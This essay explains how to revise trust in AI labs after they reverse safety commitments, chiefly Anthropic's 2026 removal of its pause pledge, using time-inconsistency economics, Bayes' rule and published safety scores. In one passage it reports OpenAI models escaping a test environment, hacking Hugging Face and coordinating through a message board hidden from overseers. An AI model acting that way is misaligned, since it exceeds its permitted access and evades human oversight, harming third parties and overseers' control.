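# How to update trust in an AI lab after it reverses a safety commitment

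## What makes a lab's promise believable

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, many of them have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, or stop training them if the protections are not ready. Such a promise is a *commitment*, a public statement that a lab will or will not do something in future, made so that others may rely on it. Labs write most of these commitments themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a well-known promise to pause training.

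A *reversal* is any revision, lapse or breach that leaves observers with less than the commitment promised. After one, people who had relied on the lab's word must decide how much to keep relying on it. They have to re-estimate the lab's *credibility*, the probability, in an observer's judgement, that the lab will keep a commitment when doing so requires giving up something it wants. The definition includes that condition because almost any lab will keep a promise to do what it wanted to do anyway.

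### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Labs make most of these commitments in a *safety framework*, a published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

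A typical framework starts from a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with an ordinary science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The lab tests its models, and if one crosses the threshold, the lab must apply stricter safeguards to both the released product and the model's weights. Product safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests. The weights are the numbers a thief would need to run the model without the lab. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it described these as "if-then" commitments. In May 2025 the company activated one such set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, for the relevant models.

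A *pause commitment* is a lab's promise that, if a model is ready before its safeguards are, it will stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine set conditions for halting release and eight set conditions for halting development, but the strength of the wording varied widely. Microsoft promised to "pause development and deployment" whenever it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Anthropic, in the version then in force, promised to pause training on a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Google DeepMind listed conditions under which further development would be acceptable, including its own assessment that security was adequate. NVIDIA wrote of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which commits the company to having such mechanisms without specifying when it must use them.

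A lab nearly always judges for itself whether it has kept its safety commitments. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Test results can also be inconclusive. Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and could not tell conclusively whether some models close to a threshold had crossed it.

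OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 illustrates what a pause can involve. In July some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that a different, unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. Its framework required it to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller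 training runs and product work continued. Whether this partial stop honoured the commitment to "halt further development" depends on whether the safeguards OpenAI had specified by then met its own Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judges.

### Who relies on the promise

Staff observe a lab most closely, and Anthropic wanted its policy to work on them first, as an "internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a requirement for launching a model. An engineer who joins a lab partly because it promised to stop is risking years of work on that promise. If the lab breaks it, she can resign, but the lab keeps everything she built. A public resignation does carry some force. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described the alarm that followed when an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and warned that labs were "gambling with our lives", though the article does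 not attribute that departure to a broken pledge.

A believable promise gives legislators a reason to let labs govern themselves a while longer. If the promise turns out to be hollow, they will have lost time, and a dangerous model may exist before there is a law to cover it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work over the long term, so there is little evidence to support waiting. Some legislatures have already acted. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document matching its practices to the Californian and European requirements. The Californian law names the topics a framework must address but lets the developer choose the thresholds, so much still depends on the lab's word.

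Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. It also noted that a safety failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, and damaged trust among business customers. Investors have to allow for months of lost revenue if they take a pause commitment seriously, and for a worse accident if they dismiss it.

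A rival lab that holds back because it believes a competitor will too loses ground in the race if the competitor does not. In April 2025, OpenAI made its own policy depend on what rivals do, saying it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. If so, one lab's reversal is also evidence about other labs' promises. Journalists have less to lose than any of these groups, but most of the public learns of a pledge through them, and a reporter who takes it at face value misinforms many people if the lab breaks it.

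### Why an honest promise can fail

A lab can break a promise that it meant to keep when it made it. The standard explanation comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always picks the best available action can end up worse off than one that has committed to a rule in advance.

One of their examples is a flood plain. To use invented numbers, suppose a group of families would gain 10 by building there instead of on higher ground. Floods would then cause them 50 in damage unless the government built a levee, which would cost taxpayers 30. The best result is that nobody builds there, so the government announces that it will never pay for a levee. If the families believed this, they would stay away, since they would lose 50 to gain 10. But they can predict that once the houses are standing, the government will build a levee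 for 30 rather than allow 50 in damage. So the families build, the taxpayers pay, and society ends up 20 worse off than if the announcement had been believable.

This is *time inconsistency*, where a promise is worth making today but not worth keeping when it falls due. In Kydland and Prescott's definition, a policy is consistent if the decision in each period is the best one, given what people have already done and given that the government will make later decisions in the same way. A promise never to build a levee fails that test. The problem arises because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker take account of how expectations about his choice shaped what people did yesterday. Kydland and Prescott insisted that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the whole future at every step. The problem doesn't require selfish officials or warring interest groups either.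 *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) stressed that it appears even in a society of identical households. A law against building on the plain would solve it, because the government would no longer have to rely on its own future restraint.

A lab's pause commitment has the same structure. The lab benefits early, as recruits join, legislators hold off, and perhaps other labs copy the policy. The burden comes later, when a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. By then the recruits have already joined, and pausing means giving up revenue and perhaps the lead.

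Rivals who keep training make this worse in a way that has no parallel in the flood plain example. A lab gives up more by pausing when its rivals continue, and the pause also achieves less, since a competitor's model with the same dangerous abilities may be released anyway. Even a lab that cared only about safety could therefore sincerely conclude, when its promise came due, that it should keep training.

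Two recent papers model the racing problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to full speed. The paper looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning at any date. This rules out promises that a firm would gain by breaking when they fall due. Under certain conditions, including one on how the firms discount the future, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates the risk in a model of a similar contest. The risk is 75.0 percent when labs race, 53.6 percent when every lab is forced to give a 25 percent share to safety, and 4.1 percent when labs coordinate on speed. The paper concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab, and notes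 that the pledge labs gave the White House in 2026 sets no penalties and does not address speed.

The percentages depend on the parameter values the modeller chose, so they should not be read as forecasts. The second model also leaves customer business out of the labs' final payoff, so it doesn't count the business a lab might gain by keeping its word or lose by breaking it. This omission matters because if a lab will still need new recruits, patient legislators and loyal customers next year, breaking a promise hurts it immediately, which makes the promise more believable.

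Anthropic had expected a "race to the top", and there is some evidence of one. Within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar ones. But writing a policy is much easier than stopping a training run, so copying the policy is only weak evidence that a lab would also copy a pause.

### Three meanings of trust

People who say they trust a lab, or no longer trust it, may be talking about its goodwill, its competence or whether it keeps its word, and the evidence for each is different.

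Anthropic's legal form bears on goodwill, the belief that the lab means well. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic could meet this duty whether or not it paused. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and took it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. An observer can believe the company is sincere about public benefit and still expect it not to pause unilaterally.

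Trusting a lab's competence means believing it can do what it sets out to do. The Hugging Face incident counted against OpenAI's competence because the company's agents had worked together for months through a message board that, according to Forlini, OpenAI did not seem to know existed. The incident gives much more reason to doubt OpenAI's monitoring than to doubt that it will stop a training run after saying it would.

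Credibility here means belief that a lab will keep a specific commitment even when doing so hurts the lab. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, distinguishes this from goodwill, noting that a company may intend to put safety first and still be unable to promise it credibly, because shareholders press it to cut corners and nobody outside enforces the promise. Much of the disagreement over reversals arises because people answer accusations about a lab's promise with evidence about its motives.

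### Why economists study central banks

Central banks, the public institutions that set interest rates and try to control inflation, are the best-studied case of promises under temptation. Kydland and Prescott used a simple relation, here in slightly tidied notation:

*u* = *u*\* + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*)

Here *u* is unemployment, *u*\* its natural level, *x* actual inflation, *x*ᵉ the inflation people expected, and λ a positive constant. Unemployment falls below its natural level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose λ is one half. If the public believes a promise of 2 percent inflation and the bank delivers 4, unemployment drops by one percentage point, so the bank is tempted to break its promise. But the public can see that temptation and comes to expect 4 percent. Unemployment then returns to its natural level, and the country is left with the extra inflation. The St. Louis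 Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the same lesson, that inflation ends up higher when the bank is free to choose each time. Economists have since applied the idea beyond monetary policy, to bank regulation and taxes for example, and it helped earn the pair the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* recounts.

Central banks make much the same promise every year, so they build up a record of kept and broken promises. Bond prices also reflect whether investors believe them. Someone lending money for ten years wants a higher interest rate if she expects 4 percent inflation than if she expects 2, so bond prices move when investors stop believing the bank. A lab's pause commitment may fall due only once or never, and no market trades on that commitment alone. Unlike a lab, a central bank also has no competitor that gains when it keeps its word. Monetary history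 can show how belief falls and recovers after a broken promise, but belief in a lab's promises may fall and recover at a different speed.

### Revising a belief by the right amount

Without a market price, an observer has to do the arithmetic personally, and the tool for it is Bayes' rule. In its most convenient form it deals in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

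posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the observer's odds before the news, and posterior odds are the odds she should hold after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the news is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For example, if one in ten patients with a sore throat has a bacterial infection, the prior odds of infection are 1 to 9. If a swab comes up positive nine times as often in infected patients as in the rest, a positive result raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. During an outbreak in which half of such patients are infected, the same result would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

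For a lab, the hypothesis is about its *type*, the hidden disposition behind its promises. A "steady" lab usually keeps its promises even when that requires sacrifice, while an "opportunistic" lab keeps them mainly when doing so serves its interests. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an event if the lab is steady, divided by its probability if the lab is opportunistic. A reversal normally has a ratio below one, so it lowers the odds that the lab is steady. But if keeping the promise had come to require so great a sacrifice that almost any lab would have reversed it, the ratio is close to one and the reversal is weak evidence about the lab's type. A kept promise is also weak evidence if keeping it required no sacrifice, because an opportunistic lab would have kept it too.

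## Establishing what was promised and what changed

An observer cannot estimate a likelihood ratio before deciding exactly what event to estimate it for. "Anthropic broke its promise to pause" and "Anthropic amended its policy, as it had always said it might" describe the same day in February 2026, and a steady lab would be much less likely to do the first than the second. The documents settle part of that disagreement. Five steps will usually get an observer as far as documents can:

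1. Collect every dated version of the promise, including announcements and changelogs. Labs replace old pages, so copies made by outsiders are useful.
2. Find the operative words. These are the verb ("will pause" or "may consider pausing"), the event that triggers the duty, and whoever decides that the event has happened.
3. Look for ways out. The text may contain an *escape clause*, a written condition under which the lab may suspend the commitment. The lab may also have kept a general right to amend the whole document.
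4. Write down what staff told outsiders the words meant, with the speaker, the date and whether anyone else can check it.
5. List what replaced the promise, and separate new duties from new aims.

The observer should then be able to tell which kind of reversal took place.

| Kind of reversal | What the lab does | What it shows about candour |
|---|---|---|
| Announced revision | Publishes a new text and states what it removed | The lab is open about the change, though perhaps not about its reasons |
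| Silent revision | Changes the text and leaves others to find out by comparing copies | Unless it was a clerical slip, the lab expected objections and avoided them |
| Breach while the text stands | Acts against a promise that it still publishes | Very bad if the lab hides it, because people go on relying on the promise; much less so if the lab reports itself |
| Missed deadline | Lets a date pass without delivering | Little, since honest work often runs late; more depends on whether the lab admits the delay before others notice |
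| Reinterpretation | Keeps the words and narrows their meaning | Hard to judge, since real ambiguity looks the same from outside; earlier statements about the meaning are the best evidence |

Candour is separate from the size of the loss, since a lab can openly abolish its most important safeguard. A change can also fall into more than one category. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), for example, the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The company must also publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, so a silent revision would also breach the policy.

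### The pause wording from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. In its October 2024 announcement of version 2, preserved in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic wrote that it was still "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment" of the same kind. The trigger for these safety requirements was a model's capability level, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached that level.

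The escape clause also widened over the same period. In version 1, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. This condition was more likely to be met, because careless competitors are a normal part of a race. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

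METR's original proposal had included a similar exception. In a passage quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), METR suggested that a lab might keep scaling if reckless rivals left it no better option. The lab would first have to exhaust the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky helped METR devise these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that became version 3.0.

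Anthropic also made smaller changes before 2026, which the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records and explains. Version 2 lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also turned one threshold, a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help, into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic also made additions, including a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

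Version 2.2, dated May 14, 2025, no longer required Anthropic's ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It activated ASL-3 that same month. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people getting around a model's filters, and that a few employees stealing the model would hardly affect this threat. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about the standard all along. Some believed it meant that even a skilled engineer with authorised access could not steal the weights, a level of security he considered unrealistic in the time available. They saw the amendment as removing a protection, while colleagues who had always read the standard less strictly saw it as closer to a clarification. Outsiders can establish only that the text became less demanding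 just as Anthropic had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic divided its policy into two parts. The first contains safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic wrote it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The old requirement to stop until risks were acceptable became one of these recommendations, so it no longer binds the company.

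The entry on AI that can automate research shows how much the two parts differ. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states, could cause catastrophe by stealing the model. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search those logs for threats. The company could do all of this and still train a model that a hostile state could steal.

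Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve" its existing ASL-3 safeguards, so people who relied on the RSP mainly to keep novices from using Claude to make biological weapons lost little. It also kept its channels for staff to report violations. In a short appendix, it promised delays in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

Two new kinds of document partly replaced the pause. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports cover public models, and also internal models that pose significantly more risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic described as "not hard commitments", although it said it would grade its progress openly and try not to lower a goal merely because it had failed to reach it. One goal was to build an internal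 method for finding ways past its filters at least as effectively as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic made all of these changes by amending the document, not by using the escape clause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a cautious lab stops while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Someone who concluded from the competitor clause in version 2 that Anthropic would pause unless a rival became dangerous would have overlooked the possibility that Anthropic would amend the commitment itself.

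Karnofsky discussed keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke the clause, and thought this would not have been obviously wrong. He objected that staff would have been working under two incompatible plans. He also feared that invoking the clause would alarm nobody, and that other labs would learn from it that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. Anthropic says the policy had not yet required a pause, so February's change belongs in the table's first row, as an announced revision made before the promise was tested.

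### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it might consider pausing even in situations the appendix does not cover, and by version 3.4 this had become "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This does not restore the old commitment, because a lab can strongly consider a pause and decide against it, and nobody outside could show that it had failed to consider one. Anthropic called the April edits mostly clarifications. A second amendment that month more clearly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

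Some later edits are harder to classify as stronger or weaker. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February text described models that could "significantly help" a capable team, while the newer one requires a model that can stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists, which sounds harder to meet. But the February text also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the newer one requires only comparable damage. In July, Anthropic replaced its promise to show unredacted Risk Reports to all regularly cleared staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees. It also committed to disclosing, in general terms, when it had removed material from the public version.

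The threshold for automated AI research changed most. In February, a model met it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if AI progress became twice as fast as both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that automation was a plausible cause and further acceleration seemed likely. If AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its former pace, they would have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without them, but this would not meet the July threshold because progress overall had not sped up.

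On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The nearest equivalent in the old policy was AI R&D-5, and Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model past that level would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Because the definitions differ, the old promise would not necessarily have required a pause or slowdown in November. Still, Anthropic withdrew that promise less than nine months before announcing that it had reached the new threshold.

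Chief executive Dario Amodei nevertheless announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic had not written any such delay into its policy and still listed the July version as current on December 2.

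### Two explanations for dropping the pause

Anthropic and Karnofsky both defended the change, but for different reasons, and an observer should record them separately.

Anthropic presented the old policy as a plan that depended on help it never received. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other labs to act, but the evidence was unclear. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards for the most dangerous models looked impossible for one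 company to achieve. RAND considered its own highest security level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

Anthropic also made a collective action argument. It said that the danger to the world depends on what all the labs do, so if the careful ones stop, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily have complied, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. In the table's terms, it chose an announced revision over a reinterpretation, which is evidence of its candour.

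Karnofsky disagreed with part of this account. He did not see the race as a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also did not think the poor prospects for regulation were recent news. His main reason for the change was that the policy had been badly designed, and he doubted that unilateral pause commitments had ever been a good idea.

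One flaw he described was the "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A policy that stops training once a lab can't show its model is safe would do so long before most politicians saw any reason to. Karnofsky expected that a lab pausing there would seem to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit.

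Karnofsky also described feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Everyone involved knew that finding a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could force a pause and badly damage the company. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions.

This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who saw the process and gained nothing obvious by admitting it. It weakens Anthropic's earlier findings that its models were below the higher thresholds, since the people making those judgements knew what a different answer would lead to. A critic might reply that any promise with real consequences creates this temptation, and that independent testing would reduce it without removing the consequences. Karnofsky favoured moving towards outside review, but he considered it experimental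 and thought it would be hard to find qualified reviewers without conflicts of interest.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic in a reply to Karnofsky's post. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. When he complained that Anthropic had gone back on an earlier, vaguer assurance about not advancing the state of the art, they answered that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Some also told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not achieve it. Habryka thought this target unachievable and correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it.

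As a public example, Habryka quoted a 2023 conversation with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. He described this kind of exchange as routine, and said that people who predicted the company would use its right to revise were often dismissed or insulted. He accepted that the right had always been in the text, but still called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

Most of those conversations were private, and Habryka was recalling them as a critic with a long-standing grievance. But Karnofsky, who was arguing the other side, agreed that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that." He also revealed a weakness in the original design. When he first promoted these policies, before he worked at Anthropic, he already believed that companies couldn't protect model weights from states if powerful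 AI arrived very soon. He supported including such goals anyway, expecting companies to object to what they couldn't do or to "figure something out" later.

Anthropic's defenders rely on the policy's text. Karnofsky pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic called the RSP "a living document", and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. Kaplan's denial is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's description of the move away from implied unilateral pauses as the biggest change in version 3.0.

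Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that other labs would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adequate replacements. They were judging whether the new policy is better than the old one, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic broke its word or was within its rights to make the change.

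The text alone establishes that a reversal took place. Anthropic made a commitment in writing, repeated it in 2024 and 2025, and then withdrew it, leaving observers with less to rely on than before. The text also shows that the company had reserved the right to do this and announced it openly, so on the evidence so far it did not breach the written policy. A regulator who had read only the documents could fairly complain that Anthropic's commitment was weaker than its name suggested, but not that the company had hidden its right to withdraw it.

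Whether Anthropic misled anyone depends on the impression its staff gave. An engineer who took a job because her future colleagues said the company had bound itself was relying on a stronger commitment than the document contained. If Habryka's account is typical, she has reason to be angry, and to give less weight to employees' interpretations of a policy when the written version is less strict. She need not conclude that they lied. Karnofsky's surprise at how firmly people came to regard the policy as binding suggests that many of them may have believed what they said.

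Neither side dwelt on a further problem with the timing. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He was one employee and the board had not yet agreed with him, so the description was accurate at the time. But for the next nine months, outsiders relied on a pause commitment that the person leading work on its replacement wanted to remove, and they could not have known this from the text.

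## Setting a starting estimate from the record

How much Anthropic's reversal on February 24, 2026 should change an observer's trust depends on what she believed the day before, and few people wrote that down. People who try to remember now are likely to recall being more suspicious than they were. Reconstructing that starting belief from evidence that existed at the time is safer. Several research groups have scored labs on safety, but most of their percentages don't measure credibility.

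### What the published scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. A framework combining the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 54.

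These marks measure the quality of the promises. The researchers assessed each text as written and warned that a company with a detailed framework might not follow it. Anthropic earned its 34 percent for version 2.2, which still contained the pause commitment. The researchers gave "may consider" a lower mark than "will", so the marks also help in interpreting a lab's record, since a spotless record is less impressive if the promises were vague.

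*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring whether companies keep their promises. It split the eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked 16 companies against them. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53.3 percent, with OpenAI at 83.3, Anthropic at 80 and Apple at 13.3.

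A company earned a point only if it had itself published the evidence by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that it did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights, but a careful company has good reason not to describe its defences. Other points were very easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway.

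The Seoul pledge to publish a framework also required little more than writing a document. Twenty companies eventually signed it, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not published a framework, so 60 percent of the signatories kept the pledge.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ from the previous winter, and its framework still got the best mark of any company's. The overall grade averages all six areas, including safety benchmarks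 and whistleblower protection, so even a prominent reversal may not show up in it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That could make the grades harsh, but it would not explain why Anthropic's grade stayed the same.

An observer should leave the index's finding about Anthropic out of her starting estimate, because it describes the event she is about to judge and she would otherwise count that event twice.

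*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and finds 306 material changes other than new commitments. Of these, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. Double counting is a smaller problem with this study. The sample includes Anthropic's February rewrite, but the share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall direction of the changes.

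Zhu also checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account. For 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings, the account did not fully identify the change. Anthropic was open about dropping the pause, but its account of that February rewrite entirely omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. One of them removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. An observer who relies on announcements will therefore miss some reversals.

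### Which promises to count

None of these studies measures how often labs keep promises that require a sacrifice, so the observer has to count cases herself. A case belongs in the count if the promise came due and keeping it required the lab to give something up. The count excludes promises that are easy to keep, because an opportunistic lab would keep them too.

She must also apply this rule before looking at the outcome. It would be unfair to count every late safety report as a broken promise while dismissing every punctual one as too easy. A punctual report does test the lab's commitment if the lab delayed a launch until the report was ready, but outsiders rarely hear about such delays. The public record therefore probably omits some kept promises as well as some unannounced reversals.

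| Date | Lab and promise | What keeping it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–26 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: bans on military use | Turning down defence work | Broken: all four reversed course |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI: a safety report with each major release | Holding back Deep Research | Broken: report came weeks late |
| March 2025 | Google: the same | Holding back Gemini 2.5 Pro | Broken: no report at launch |
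| May 2025 | Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for any model that might need them | Extra security and filtering for Claude Opus 4 | Kept, after some loosening |
| July 2025 | xAI: sharing evaluation results | Holding back Grok 4 | Broken: no model card at launch |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic: limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Losing a Pentagon contract | Kept |

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) provides the evidence on Google and OpenAI. Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art, and it advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. On April 2 a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one. A delay of a few weeks did limited harm, but Google could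 have avoided it by launching later. Stelling and colleagues recorded a similar lapse at xAI.

The ASL-3 case was more demanding than it looks, because Anthropic applied the safeguards without having established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy required them unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so Anthropic was doing what it had promised and no more. It had also relaxed the standard on insiders that same month, so a strict scorer might call the promise half kept.

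The main count below treats the four labs that changed course on their military bans as one case. They did so over the same period, and each could see what the others were doing, so their decisions provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Some people would not call the bans safety commitments at all, because they were rules about how customers could use the models.

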